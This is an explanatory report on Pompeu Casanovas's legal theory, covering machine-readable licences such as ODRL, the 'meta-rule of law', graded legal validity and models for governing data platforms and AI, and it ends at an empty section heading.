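# Pompeu Casanovas on the rule of law and legal governance in digital ecosystems

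## From machine-readable licences to a meta-rule of law: the 2015 proposal

Pompeu Casanovas is a legal philosopher who taught for many years at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, where he headed the Institute of Law and Technology. He studies the rule of law, the principle that law binds both rulers and ruled, and what happens to it when software applies rules that officials and judges used to apply.

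Theorists disagree about how much the rule of law requires. On the formal version, which Lon Fuller and Joseph Raz defended in the twentieth century, rules must be public, general, clear and stable so that people can plan their lives around them, a test that a harsh law can meet. The substantive version also requires laws to respect fundamental rights, so a clear, public law that stripped a minority of its property would fail it.

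The principle also has two lineages. English lawyers located it in the courts. A. V. Dicey wrote in 1885 that it meant above all that ordinary judges held a minister to the same law as anyone else. Nineteenth-century German jurists started from the state, and required their *Rechtsstaat*, roughly a "state under law", to act through general statutes. After 1945 the West German constitution added rights that bind the legislature too. Casanovas (2015), in *Conceptualisation of Rights and Meta-Rule of Law for the Web of Data*, draws on both traditions. He credits the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, the Englishman H. L. A. Hart and the American Karl Llewellyn with the common aim of restricting arbitrary power by "subordinating it to the scope of well-defined laws".

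Metadata are data about other data, such as a file's author, date or terms of use. Linked data are facts published online in a form that programs can read and combine. Each fact is a three-part statement, such as (Berlin, has population, 3.5 million), and each thing has its own web address, so a program can move from one dataset to the next. A computational ontology supplies the terms for these statements by listing kinds of things, such as works, persons and licences, and the relations that can hold between them. Casanovas calls all of this the Web of Data.

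Casanovas's 2015 article grew out of a seminar in Melbourne that May, and he calls its contents "preliminary thoughts". It starts with the licences that media companies attach to films and songs, rather than with constitutional theory.

### Licences that software can carry out

A rights expression language is a formal language for stating who may, must or must not do what with a digital resource. Mark Stefik developed an early one at Xerox PARC in the 1990s, and companies soon built their own to control what customers did with digital goods. Enforcing these terms requires software that reads them and acts on them, called digital rights management (DRM). In one common design, the publisher of a film adds a header to the file that lists the customer's rights, and the player checks the header before opening the film.

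Casanovas takes his example from Apple's iTunes store, where a rented film deleted itself thirty days after download, or twenty-four hours after the customer began to watch. The rental fits the five-part pattern he adopts for licences in general. Víctor Rodríguez-Doncel and co-authors in Madrid designed that pattern for datasets in 2013.

| Part of the pattern | The film rental |
|---|---|
| Rights expression | permission |
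| Action | play |
| Agent | the customer who paid |
| Resource | the film file |
| Condition | within 30 days of download and within 24 hours of first play |

A full licence combines several of these expressions, and a second might oblige the customer to pay. Suppose none of them mentions lending the film to a neighbour.

If the customer had bought the film on disc, that silence would have worked in their favour. Under the American first sale doctrine, a copyright owner who has sold a copy cannot stop the buyer from lending it, reselling it or throwing it away. The doctrine reflects a broader assumption, which Casanovas attributes to Kelsen, that the law permits whatever it does not expressly forbid. The player, by contrast, looks for a permission that matches the request and does nothing if it finds none. *Licensing Patterns for Linked Data*, by Rodríguez-Doncel, Suárez-Figueroa and colleagues,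 compares six rights languages and finds that one of them, MPEG-21 REL, can grant rights but cannot declare bans. A system that opens files only for a matching grant does not need bans. The default is therefore reversed, and the licence forbids whatever it does not expressly permit. Casanovas takes this point from a 2011 article by the legal scholar V. Moscon.

The reversal is real but narrower than the slogan suggests. Copyright law already reserves copying to the owner, so a licence that didn't mention copying never allowed it. The reversal affects acts that the law leaves free, such as lending, reselling or quoting a scene in a review. It also comes from the software that enforces the licence, not from the language the licence is written in. A Creative Commons licence on an ordinary web page is machine-readable too, but it blocks nothing. The problem now extends beyond film rentals. *Denotational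 Semantics for ODRL* (2026), a paper on policy conflicts in European data exchanges, describes a "default deny" posture that blocks legitimate sharing.

For a while at least, customers could get round the rental limit by setting the computer's clock about twenty years ahead, renting and starting a film, and then setting the clock back, which gave them a twenty-year rental. The software applied the encoded condition correctly, but to a false date. Casanovas tells the story to show that people resist such restrictions, and he adds that Apple dropped DRM from its music files in 2009. The story also shows, though he makes less of this, that a formal rule is only as reliable as the facts it is given.

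### A class called Rule

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) was part of the reaction against closed systems. Renato Iannella, its main inventor, complained in 2001 that DRM had concentrated on protecting content and neglected the rights of users and creators. His language is open, anyone can extend its vocabulary, and it requires no particular DRM software.

An ODRL policy is a group of rules. Permission, Prohibition and Duty are separate subclasses of a general class, Rule, which holds their common features. The current World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) specification, *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018), includes a case very close to the rental, in which a company grants a named person permission to play a film file. Adding a date constraint would set the time limit, and adding a duty would make payment a precondition.

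ODRL's designers created the class Rule to avoid writing nearly the same code three times. Casanovas stresses that they did not base this choice on legal philosophy or on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In ODRL, a "permission" triggers action by a machine. He accepts this as engineering, since it keeps licensing feasible and payments effective, but he worries that "nothing guarantees that Rule work in a democratic way", or in line with ethical principles or a constitution.

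Suppose a landlord's platform issues an ODRL policy that forbids tenants to copy their own payment records. W3C defines two kinds of checking software. A validator tests whether a policy has the right properties with the right types of value, and an evaluator determines whether the parties have done what the rules require. The landlord's policy can pass both checks. The format records who issued the rule in an "assigner" field, but neither check covers whether the assigner had authority to issue it.

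### From well-defined laws to well-defined metadata

Casanovas connects this gap to the rule of law in a few steps. Attaching a licence to a dataset informs users of their rights. Choosing one licence over another also settles the legal relation between the user, the data and their owner. Once machines carry out long, traceable chains of such acts, a new layer of regulation exists, written mostly by companies, standards bodies and online communities. He compares the pieces to Lego blocks, and the open question is how they must be put together for the result to count as legal. Neither the class Rule, nor a large vocabulary, nor compliance by design (building legal requirements into software) answers that question.

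Casanovas also has a grimmer reason to care about metadata, which is that power is already exercised through data, whatever jurists think of it. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, said in a public debate, "We kill people based on metadata."

Casanovas keeps the old definition of the rule of law and adds a parallel to it. Where power is exercised through data, "well-defined metadata" should restrain its arbitrary use, as well-defined laws restrain rulers. He calls this the meta-rule of law. The article uses the term in two very different senses, first for the new layer of machine-readable regulation itself and, a few pages later, for the safeguards that the layer lacks. His later work defines the term more fully.

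The parallel is fairly good for the formal version of the rule of law. Metadata can be public, uniform and precise, and a licence that a program can read in a second has obvious advantages over a forty-page one that no customer finishes. But laws restrain a ruler partly because the ruler cannot rewrite them at will and an independent body can enforce them. The landlord's policy consists of well-defined metadata, yet it can be as arbitrary as the landlord likes. Hayden's example fits the parallel even less well, because an intelligence agency is not a licensee and a licence attached to a phone record would not restrain it. Casanovas recognises that more is needed and calls for "intermediate institutions" that would combine global ethics, enforceable law, non-binding standards and policies. In 2015, however, he specified no such body and no way for people wronged through the use of metadata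 to appeal.

### What became of the licences

Casanovas cites a 2014 survey that found machine-readable licence information in only 9.96% of datasets. He labels the sample as DBpedia, a dataset drawn from Wikipedia, but *Adoption of the Linked Data Best Practices in Different Topical Domains* (Schmachtenberg, Bizer and Paulheim, 2014) reports a crawl of linked data in general, covering about a thousand datasets. The share had fallen from 17.84% in 2011, largely because of an influx of small social-networking datasets, which made up about half of the new sample and seldom had licences. Without them, the figure is roughly 15%. More than half of the licensed datasets came from governments, and no geographic dataset had a licence.

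Casanovas predicted that attaching licences would soon be the dominant practice. No later survey repeats the 2014 one, and the nearest evidence is mixed. *A Framework to Assess Knowledge Graphs Accountability* (2023) reports that more than half of a small sample of 26 linked-data sources gave general details such as a publisher or a licence. The results are worse outside linked data. *Open Data on GitHub* (2023) counted 802 million data files on that code-hosting site and detected no licence for 75.9% of them. Licence labels can also be wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit of datasets for training language models, compared the labels on hosting sites with the actual terms and found that GitHub's labels were too permissive in 29% of cases and Hugging Face's in 27%. A false label is arguably worse than none for a theory that relies on well-defined metadata, because software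 will act on the label.

ODRL itself was more successful. In 2015 it was still a community group's project, but in February 2018 the World Wide Web Consortium made it a Recommendation, its term for an official standard. According to *World Wide Web Consortium Embraces ODRL Rights Language* (2018), a post on the blog Copyright and Technology, this would have seemed extremely unlikely ten or fifteen years earlier. The language's use has since moved from films and ringtones to data. According to *From Instructions to ODRL Usage Policies* (2025), two large European initiatives for exchanging data between organisations, Gaia-X and the International Data Spaces Association, rely on it for their usage policies.

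ODRL's foundations have lagged behind its uptake. *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (2025) notes that in August 2025 the official account of what ODRL expressions mean was still a draft, written in ordinary prose. Cimmino and Fornara (2025), in *Improving ODRL 2.2*, add that the standard contains an ontology but does not cover enforcement. A third version may fill these gaps. At a London workshop in July 2026, Iannella (2026) presented a roadmap that proposes a working group from January 2027 to December 2028, with policy evaluation among its tasks.

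Jurists have long complained that formal languages do not capture the subtleties of legal language. Casanovas replies, "But I don't think they have to." He argues that tools for the Web of Data have a different purpose from imitating how people use words in particular cases.

He is right about the film rental, since checking whether thirty days have passed takes no interpretation, but "non-commercial" does need interpreting. In March 2014 the regional court in Cologne read that term in a Creative Commons licence as allowing only purely private use, which Casanovas himself says was not what the licence meant. The judgment did not change the machine-readable tag. *Denotational Semantics for ODRL* lists fourteen ODRL condition terms, covering such matters as purpose, place and language, that a program cannot interpret without outside knowledge. Kebede, Sileno and van Engers (2020) tried ODRL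 on practical cases in *A critical reflection on ODRL* and also found limits on what it could represent.

The reply therefore holds as long as a person can consult the legal text behind the tag. Creative Commons allows this by publishing each licence in three layers: a legal text, a plain summary and a machine-readable version. Where a player or a data exchange enforces only the machine-readable layer, the formal rule is all that applies to users in practice, without the subtleties it leaves out.

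### Two kinds of model, and the case for ethics

How closely an encoded rule must match its legal source is also a central issue in a companion article, *Semantic Web Regulatory Models* (Casanovas 2014), which appeared in print in 2015 with the subtitle *Why Ethics Matter*. Casanovas uses "regulatory model" to mean the set of rules, standards and values that governs one platform, and he distinguishes two sorts of model.

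A normative model expresses rights and duties in formal logic so that programs can reason about them. Examples include ODRL licences and a 2013 system by Guido Governatori and co-authors that combines the licences of several datasets into one that respects them all. Such models rest on the assumptions that the encoded rules match the legal texts and that those texts are valid law. An institutional model has to organise people as well as software, often across several legal systems, and legal validity cannot be assumed.

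His example of an institutional model is CAPER, an EU-funded platform on which police forces share and analyse openly available information about organised crime. Its engineers built an ontology of crimes from Interpol's classification and a multilingual one, including slang, for searching the web. These were not enough, because the same conduct may be a crime in Britain and lawful in Spain, and no list of concepts determines which officer may collect which information or how long the platform keeps it. The regulatory model therefore combines binding law, soft law, agency policies and ethical guidelines, and investigators took part in the discussions that shaped it. Casanovas treats validity as a property of that whole arrangement, an idea he later developed. Several police agencies were testing the software when he wrote, but he reports no measurements of whether the model changed what investigators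 did, and concedes that metrics for the ethical part are "far from clear". He also calls the distinction between the two sorts of model pragmatic.

Both sorts belong to what he calls relational law, which grows out of the economic, social and political ties among internet users, through dialogue and agreed procedures as well as command. He and Marta Poblet set out the related notion of relational justice in 2008. He points to eBay, which was then handling about 60 million disputes a year.

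Casanovas then makes the much bolder claim that ethics is the only kind of regulation able to constitute a global space. He argues briefly that law always belongs to some jurisdiction and the web's global space lies outside all of them, so "if it is legal, it cannot be global". For support, he compares the principles of privacy by design, linked data, free access to legal information and online dispute resolution. He finds a "striking coincidence" in their aims, structure and even number, and takes this as a sign of common ethical ground.

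The comparison proves less than Casanovas wants. Ann Cavoukian had earlier reworked the seven "laws of identity" that Kim Cameron of Microsoft published in 2005, so her seven privacy principles were not an independent discovery. Tim Berners-Lee's first list for linked data had four entries, which Casanovas spread over seven rows to fit his table. Cameron also wrote that he specifically did not mean his laws as "legal or moral precepts", which Casanovas quotes in a footnote. Several of the rules are purely technical, such as "Use HTTP addresses so that people can look things up". That rule does at least as much to create a global space as any principle of respect or fairness, and web standards like it apply in every country without being law or ethics.

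The argument from jurisdiction works only if "legal" means "belonging to a state or to an order that states have set up", but the same article describes relational law as law that arises from dialogue among users anywhere. If relational law is law, then some law can be global. Otherwise it is only ethics under another name, and the argument's conclusion is true by definition and gives no guidance on how to regulate. Casanovas also supplies evidence that principles alone are weak. He remarks how hard it was to find a real internet service that had put data protection by design into practice, years after regulators had endorsed the idea.

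The more modest claim that ethics is one necessary ingredient among several, as it is in the CAPER model, still holds. No single legal system covers the web, so people who build platforms across borders need some shared principles before they can agree on rules. The CAPER work shows what drawing up such rules involves.

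## What makes a linked data system legal: the 2019 account

In 2015 Casanovas used the term "meta-rule of law" in two senses and named no institution that could protect people from the abuse of metadata. He returned to both problems in *Legal Linked Data Ecosystems and the Rule of Law* (Poblet, Casanovas and Rodríguez-Doncel 2019), written with Marta Poblet, of RMIT University in Melbourne, and Víctor Rodríguez-Doncel, whose licence pattern he had borrowed. The chapter has two aims. The first is to embed the protections of the substantive rule of law in the languages of the Web of Data, which is what "meta-rule of law" now means. The second is to create the social conditions in which those protections take hold. The chapter is part of *Linked Democracy*, a book about how people use open linked data to make collective decisions.

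The authors treat the rule of law as a design ideal rather than a fact about the web, where they concede that a few corporations can invade privacy and usually do. They also warn that principles and values "cannot be fully modelled" in computer systems, citing attempts to code privacy by design as evidence. That warning considerably weakens the first aim, since somebody still has to judge what is proportionate and hear complaints. The authors propose compliance through design, which combines partial automation with human interpretation and institutions.

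### Ostrom's principles beside a list of rights

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied communities that manage a common fishery, pasture or irrigation system without a private owner or close control by the state. She found that the lasting ones tended to follow eight principles. Poblet and colleagues set these beside the rights and protections of the rule of law. Four of the pairs are:

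| Ostrom's principle | Right or protection |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Right to assemble |
| People affected by the rules help to change them | Voting and free speech |
| Sanctions that rise in steps | Self-regulation, privacy and data protection |
| Cheap ways to resolve conflicts | Access to justice |

The pairs on voting and on access to justice apply well to a data platform. On the landlord's platform described earlier, tenants would have a say in the rule against copying their own payment records, and a tenant who objected to the rule would have an affordable way to contest it.

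The other two pairings are looser. The table matches Ostrom's boundaries, which keep outsiders away from a shared resource, with the right to assemble, which protects people who want to gather. It matches graduated sanctions with self-regulation and privacy, although proportionality, the principle that a penalty should fit the offence, is an obvious legal counterpart. The authors call the alignment "raw" and do not argue for each pairing.

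The authors acknowledge a problem of scale. Ostrom's rules come from the communities that live under them, which is seldom how large data platforms work. The authors quote a proposal by Jeremy Pitt and co-authors that communities could analyse data from sensors and users to anticipate shortages and act together. This would mean watching members closely. The table pairs Ostrom's principle of monitoring with privacy and data protection, but this alignment gives no guidance on how much monitoring a community may do before it breaches its members' privacy.

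### Publishing a law, and encoding it

According to Poblet and colleagues, a working legal order in most areas of public law requires a legislature to enact a law and post it on an official site. It also requires people to understand the law, accept it and put it into practice.

Encoding the law does not close the gap either. Many designers of legal software aim for isomorphism, a one-to-one correspondence between the rules in a formal model and the passages of legal text they express. Thomas Gordon, Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo put isomorphism first in their 2009 list of requirements for legal rule languages. The list also includes a rule's jurisdiction, its dates of effect and the ways a more specific, higher or later rule can defeat it. The three found that no existing language met every requirement.

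Isomorphism has practical advantages. When each formal rule points to its provision, a programmer knows what to change after an amendment, and a user can ask to see the legal text behind a result. LegalRuleML, a standard language for legal rules, is based on this idea, and its designers insist that only the text is legally binding.

Poblet and her co-authors find the assumption convenient but deny that statutes can be translated directly into formal languages. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, for example, forbids organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than necessary. A programmer who encodes that provision has to replace "necessary" with a period, a test or a person to ask, and each choice is an interpretation that the text does not supply. The authors borrow a wider point from the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins, who wrote that explaining how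 a blind man finds his way means considering the man, the stick and the street. By analogy, a statute is only one part of what gives a rule its meaning in an office or on a platform.

The two camps are closer than they sound. LegalRuleML's designers don't try to explain how interpretations arise, and they offer a way to record rival ones. One-to-one correspondence can therefore serve as a record of where each rule came from. The objection is strong when the encoded rule fully replaces the provision, as with the film player.

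The authors use the term "socio-legal ecosystem" for everything beyond the text and the code: all the processes, interactions and exchanges of information through which people put a regulatory system into practice, from its design to its monitoring and its users' behaviour. Such a system needs institutions that strengthen some body of law or rights, active participation by the people concerned, and intermediate institutions to anchor it in social life. It also needs security and trust, which people can only bring about indirectly.

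Araszkiewicz and Casanovas (2016) had already called for these "intermediate anchoring institutions" in *On Legal Validity*. Their examples include privacy by design and the regulation of emerging transnational markets. These are bodies of rules and practice rather than organisations that a wronged tenant could write to, so the gap Casanovas left in 2015 remains largely open.

### The regulatory quadrant

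A platform is usually subject to more than one kind of rule, and Poblet and colleagues sort the sources of these rules along two axes. One is binding power, the force that institutions can apply, and the other is social dialogue, which covers negotiation, compromise, mediation and agreement. The sources form four clusters. Hard law relies more on binding power, soft law relies more on dialogue, and the other two clusters are policy and ethics. Each cluster has its own word for compliance and contributes one property to the whole system.

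| Cluster | Example | Kind of compliance | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard law | a data protection statute | abidance | enforceability |
| Policy | a company's security rules | conformance | efficiency |
| Soft law | a non-binding code of practice | accordance | effectiveness |
| Ethics | respect for a platform's users | congruence | fairness |

The authors say little about how the four words differ, but ordinary usage helps. A company abides by a statute because a court can make it do so. A web page conforms to a coding standard, and a program can check this quickly. Accordance with a code of practice depends more on what the parties have agreed, and congruence with an ethical principle means, more loosely, that conduct fits the principle.

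The authors admit that the clusters overlap. They list W3C standards under policy but acknowledge that these are also a form of soft law. A corporate policy can bind people more tightly in practice than some statutes do, and ethics can be part of the other three clusters. They offer the quadrant as a "conceptual compass" for a first sorting of norms, and it is suited to little more than that.

### Validity as a property of the whole system

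In orthodox legal theory, a norm is either valid or not, depending on whether it belongs to a legal system. Contreras (2024), in *Validity and Invalidation*, summarizes the usual view that a legal power must be exercised correctly to create a valid act. For example, a will without the required witnesses is wholly invalid.

Casanovas first departed from this picture in a single-authored paper, *A Note on Validity in Law and Regulatory Systems* (2012), which outlined a model for the CAPER police platform. In this model, validity is a second-order property that depends on four others: enforceability, efficiency, effectiveness and justice. The 2019 chapter keeps the idea but usually calls justice "fairness". Once the four properties reach a predetermined threshold, validity emerges gradually from the working of the whole system, including its people and software, and belongs to the system rather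 than to each norm separately.

A "threshold" divides systems into valid and invalid ones, but a property acquired "gradually" has no such dividing line. The two terms are compatible only if a system can move towards the threshold, or further past it, while the threshold still determines whether the system is valid.

Poblet and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of the word:

- **Positive validity** is the classical kind, which a norm has because an official body enacted it.
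- **Composite validity** comes from official norms in combination with stakeholder governance, negotiation and ethics. It corresponds most closely to the four properties.
- **Formal validity** concerns the representation of rules in a formal language and the consistency of the result.
- **Ecological validity** is the extent to which institutions anchor a set of rules in a particular setting.

The landlord's policy on payment records may have only formal validity. The term "ecological validity" comes from psychology, where it describes how far research findings hold in everyday life. The authors illustrate it with an example from Pitt and Ada Diaconescu, in which communities run their own energy supply. Each community can have sound rules and still suffer a power cut if all of them draw too much at once, so ecological validity depends on how well shared institutions coordinate them.

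### When software runs a mediation

The chapter's test case is an electronic institution, software that sets the rules for an activity and lets participants act only within them. In *Towards a Platform for Online Mediation*, Noriega and López describe a prototype they developed in connection with the Catalan government's White Book on Mediation. Casanovas, Poblet and López Cobo present the White Book in *Relational Justice* as groundwork for a general statute on mediation.

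The prototype has three roles: party, mediator and staff. In a mediated negotiation, the first party sends an offer to the mediator, who either passes it on or asks for changes. The second party can accept it, make a counteroffer, switch to another form of mediation or withdraw. If a deadline passes without agreement, the staff role closes the session.

If two neighbours use this software to settle a quarrel over a fence, follow its protocol at every step and accept the same offer, the outcome has formal validity. Poblet and colleagues hold that formal validity is not enough to make the outcome legal. People can also use such software informally, as a mere tool, and its outcome becomes legally valid only within a set of social relationships that gives value to its steps. They express this through "affordances", the properties of an environment that people perceive, endorse and sometimes change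 by acting.

This is sensible, but it does not tell the neighbours which relationships suffice. Existing law is more specific. Under Spain's 2012 mediation statute, they can take their agreement to a notary and turn it into an enforceable title. They have either taken this step or not, and smooth functioning cannot replace it. The wider social conditions also matter because they determine whether anyone uses the procedure. Noriega and López report only that people tried out the specifications through a "rather primitive interface", and considered total automation "probably unadvisable". More than a decade after the White Book, the Open University of Catalonia's article *Online dispute mediation yet to make a big breakthrough* (2024) still placed online dispute resolution in the region at a very early stage.

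### Putting numbers on validity

How the four properties combine matters a good deal. In an example invented for this report, a housing platform ranks applicants for flats. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scores 0.9 for enforceability, 0.8 for efficiency and 0.9 for effectiveness, but only 0.2 for fairness, because its ranking rule pushes single parents to the bottom.

If each property must score at least 0.5, the platform fails on fairness and is not valid. If an assessor instead averages the four scores and sets an overall pass mark of 0.65, the platform is valid with 0.7, because the three good scores make up for the bad one. A geometric mean, the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, is lowered more by low scores. It is 0.6 here, so the platform falls below the 0.65 pass mark and is not valid.

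The thresholds matter as much as the formula. If whoever sets them lowers the fairness threshold to 0.2, the platform passes the first test, but single parents are no better off. Under the strict test, however, a platform with scrupulously fair rules and a slow, expensive complaints office could fail on efficiency alone and so not count as legal, though most lawyers would consider it legal but badly run.

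Ciambra and Casanovas (2014), in *Drafting a composite indicator of validity for regulatory models and legal systems*, tried to measure a norm's validity using four scores but did not settle whether a high score can offset a low one. They wrote that validity is less than or equal to the sum of the scores, which would allow offsetting, though they added that the expression was not really a formula. Elsewhere in the paper, they require all four scores to reach a threshold, which rules offsetting out.

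They proposed a source of evidence for each property. For efficiency, they chose a small part of the World Bank's rule-of-law indicators, and for effectiveness, two frameworks that companies use to manage information security. For enforceability, they proposed estimating in advance how smoothly officials could apply a norm. Justice was the hardest to assess because it depends on people's perceptions, and they suggested analysing the language people use to express them. In the housing example, that method could easily miss the problem if single parents were a small minority of users.

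The paper's definitions of efficiency and effectiveness also need correcting. It first defines efficiency as the quality of outcomes and effectiveness as results in relation to cost, which reverses the usual meanings, but a later passage uses the terms in their usual sense.

The project did not get far. Ciambra and Casanovas followed an OECD checklist that runs from theory through data selection to the normalisation of scores. They placed their work at the second stage and called the indicator "embryonic". They intended to test it on CAPER but reported no scores. Five years later Poblet and colleagues still described it as a preliminary attempt.

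### Degrees of validity and legal certainty

The idea that legal validity comes in degrees is hard to reconcile with the certainty that the formal rule of law requires. A single parent whom the housing platform has turned away wants to know whether its ranking rule is lawful, and cannot learn this from a validity score of 0.6.

Casanovas's account seems to have drawn little attention and no direct published critique. The repository of the Autonomous University of Barcelona lists three Web of Science citations for the 2019 chapter by Poblet and colleagues. The nearest criticism concerns an older theory by the Danish jurist Alf Ross, who held that a rule is more valid the more confidently one can predict that judges will apply it. Eliasz and Załuski (2015), in *Critical Remarks on Alf Ross's Probabilistic Concept of Validity*, reply that anyone making such predictions must first know which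 rules are candidates, and that the ordinary yes-or-no test of validity largely identifies them. They add that degrees of validity do not change anyone's duties, since a rule with a low score binds as fully as one with a high score. A minimum threshold would give the scores some legal meaning, but they think any threshold would be arbitrary.

The first and last of these points also apply to Casanovas. Ciambra and Casanovas define enforceability as the possibility of arguing a norm in court as the basis for a ruling, and a court will normally ask first whether the norm is valid in the ordinary sense. They also do not say who should set the thresholds, or how. The point about duties is weaker against a theory that grades whole systems, although the 2014 paper switches between systems and single norms.

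Eliasz and Załuski exempt graded accounts such as Lon Fuller's, in which law can have certain general features to varying degrees. Casanovas's account is also graded, but he wants empirical measurements, as Ross did, so the exemption only partly covers him.

Poblet and colleagues maintain that their view is compatible with the classical definition. They apply that definition to the model an analyst builds from norms and arguments, and say that further conditions, which vary with the context, determine whether a working system counts as legal. Araszkiewicz and Casanovas had worked out the argumentative side in more detail. They presume that a norm is valid if it went through the proper procedure and came into force, and no repealing norm has done so since. An opponent can rebut this presumption with strong reasons. In the same paper, they nonetheless describe validity as a continuum, say that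 software cannot compute all of it, and leave the choice of metrics open.

The two definitions are compatible if they concern different things, but then "validity" is a confusing name for the second. In *What is legal validity?*, Hage distinguishes source validity, which depends on whether a competent agent made something in the proper way, from efficacy, which sociologists use to describe law from outside. Much of what the four scores would measure is efficacy, with fairness added. Ciambra and Casanovas nearly concede this when they write that their indicator very likely measures the "institutional strengthening" of a system. If the score is given that name, it can vary by degree without making the law less certain, because each rule is still either valid or not, and the score describes how well the arrangements around the rules work.

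Casanovas and his co-authors go further in the 2019 chapter, concluding that legality can come from the grassroots as well as from the state, and that theorists can give up the sharp divide between legality and legitimacy, which they associate with Max Weber. But the divide is useful to the rejected applicant. She can sue if the ranking rule is unlawful, or campaign for a new statute if it is lawful but unjust. If a single score combined legality and legitimacy, she would have to separate them again to know which to do.

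## Legal governance as distinct from regulation: 2019 to 2022

Casanovas and his co-authors use "legal governance" for the work that turns a collection of rules into a functioning legal system. It covers selecting rules from many sources, putting them into practice and checking the results. Regulation means the rules and instruments themselves, such as the GDPR. A housing platform engages in legal governance when it works out which of its files the GDPR covers, writes a routine for deleting old ones, appoints someone to hear complaints and checks that the deletions worked.

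In *The middle-out approach*, Pagallo, Casanovas and Madelin (2019) define legal governance as a process with two directions. In one, rules, principles and values bring legal instruments into wider regulatory systems. In the other, people represent and apply the law through formal languages, computational ontologies and machine learning. In *Law, Socio-Legal Governance, the Internet of Things, and Industry 4.0*, Casanovas, de Koker and Hashmi (2022) also call for empirical definitions of terms such as "enforcement" and "validity", so that an assessor can measure how well a system works. Casanovas supplied the concepts and the first draft of the 2022 article. Louis de Koker, a commercial lawyer, and Mustafa Hashmi, a computer scientist, were his colleagues at La Trobe University in Melbourne.

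The phrase "legal governance" already had other uses. In development policy, the World Bank used it to mean governance through courts and fair procedures, which would protect small companies and entrepreneurs. Scholars of emerging stock markets used it to mean law enforcement by courts and regulators. Casanovas and his co-authors draw from this literature the lesson that legal instruments alone often fail to produce the intended economic and social effects.

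Corporate and IT governance approach the law from the company's point of view. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made managers more responsible for their companies' financial statements. Companies invested in compliance to avoid fines, and management frameworks such as COBIT came to include legal requirements. Within such a framework, a leak of personal data is a business risk, but legal governance in Casanovas's sense also has to cover the civil rights of the people whose data is held.

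The main claim of the 2022 article is that "more laws and more regulations, standards, and regulators" will not create order where people and connected machines act together. The resulting behaviour is partly human and partly computational, and it happens too often and too fast for courts to handle case by case. Competition law, for instance, can settle only some of the disputes over who may use data from connected cars. Casanovas and his co-authors don't want to discard existing law, which they expect to go on working elsewhere, alongside new forms of governance.

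The claim is plausible if it means that more rules are not enough by themselves. But the article describes no case in which additional rules failed and a better arrangement of the existing ones succeeded. Its account of Sarbanes-Oxley partly suggests the opposite, since a new statute with penalties pushed companies to build their compliance systems.

### Between command and self-regulation

Pagallo and his co-authors use the term "middle-out" layer, borrowed from computer science, for everything between a legislature's commands and an industry's voluntary code. They compare arrangements in this layer by how the law interacts with markets, social norms and technology, and by the kinds of legal rule involved. To classify the rules, they use Hart's distinction between primary rules, which govern what people do, and secondary rules, which govern how officials make, change and apply the primary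 ones.

The law can lose out to other forces. For example, the EU adopted a directive on electronic money in 2000, but services such as PayPal soon outgrew it, and legislators had to replace it in 2009. Law and technology can also reinforce each other, as when two 1996 copyright treaties gave legal backing to digital locks like the one on the rented film.

The main example is the GDPR, a case of co-regulation, in which public authorities and private organisations share the regulatory work. Article 5(1) lists principles, such as collecting no more data than a purpose requires. Article 5(2) makes organisations accountable, meaning they must be able to prove compliance but largely choose how to achieve it. A landlord's platform might encrypt its tenants' records or replace their names with codes. Secondary rules limit this freedom. For instance, if an impact assessment finds a high risk that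 the platform has not reduced, the platform must consult the supervisory authority before it starts processing the data.

Pagallo and colleagues doubt that this model would work for AI in general. In 2019 AI had no agreed list of enforceable principles, it raised problems well beyond personal data, and separate rules already applied to cars, drones and medicine. They therefore compare the model with two alternatives.

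| Model | Source of the principles | Role of public bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Co-regulation, as in the GDPR | legislation | supervise organisations and hear complaints |
| Monitored self-regulation, proposed by Andrea Renda | the market and social norms | watch, and step in if services seem unlikely to follow EU ethics guidelines |
| Coordination mechanisms | existing law, plus standards developed through consultation | run test zones and an observatory, perhaps with an oversight agency |

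They object to monitored self-regulation because it gives too little weight to the law that already covers AI. Their doubts about co-regulation have held up less well. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024. *Compliance, Regtech, and smart legal ecosystems* (Casanovas, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) quotes the European Commission's original proposal for the Act, which let providers of AI systems choose the precise technical means of meeting its requirements, within standards or general engineering knowledge. This is close to the division of labour in the GDPR.

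"Middle-out" is also a very broad category. Chris Marsden's scale of self- and co-regulation, which Pagallo and his co-authors cite, has eleven steps, and nearly all of them lie between the extremes. Calling a regime middle-out therefore reveals little about it. Pagallo and his co-authors expressly decline to judge whether any of their models can meet the challenges of its field. They offer a way of comparing regimes, and the useful part is the detail about who sets the principles, who chooses the means and who can step in.

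### The S.M.A.R.T. model

The coordination mechanisms come from AI4People, a forum of researchers, companies, civil society groups and EU institutions launched in 2018. AI4People's *On Good AI Governance* (2019), which Pagallo, Casanovas and Madelin wrote with seven others, recommends governance that is Scalable, Modular, Adaptable, Reflexive and Technologically-savvy.

A city that wants to allow delivery drones could begin with a test zone, like the one that opened in Antwerp's harbour in January 2019. A modular scheme would keep the rules on flight safety separate from those on filming, so that officials could revise one set without reopening the other. An adaptable scheme would change as results came in. Under a reflexive scheme, overseers would regularly review the risks, and they would need to be technologically savvy enough to understand the drones' software. To scale the scheme up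 to more cities, the authorities would add resources to the bodies that coordinate it.

AI4People attaches fourteen priority actions to the model. Five, such as new school curricula on AI, are top-down; four are bottom-up "forms of engagement"; and five are coordination mechanisms. However, three of the coordination mechanisms (public participation, debate across disciplines and a European observatory for AI) also appear among the forms of engagement, so the middle layer is less distinct than it appears in the diagrams. The paper then sets out a toolbox of eleven instruments, including dispute resolution, regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials) and an oversight agency.

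The model is a set of design goals that nobody had tested as a whole, though some of its parts existed. Japan had run special zones for robotics and AI since 2003, with relaxed rules such as those on road traffic and radio. Pagallo and his co-authors list these zones but don't say what regulators learned from them. AI4People also concedes that self-regulation sometimes works well, as with PEGI, the age-rating system that the European games industry created.

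### Checking from the inside out

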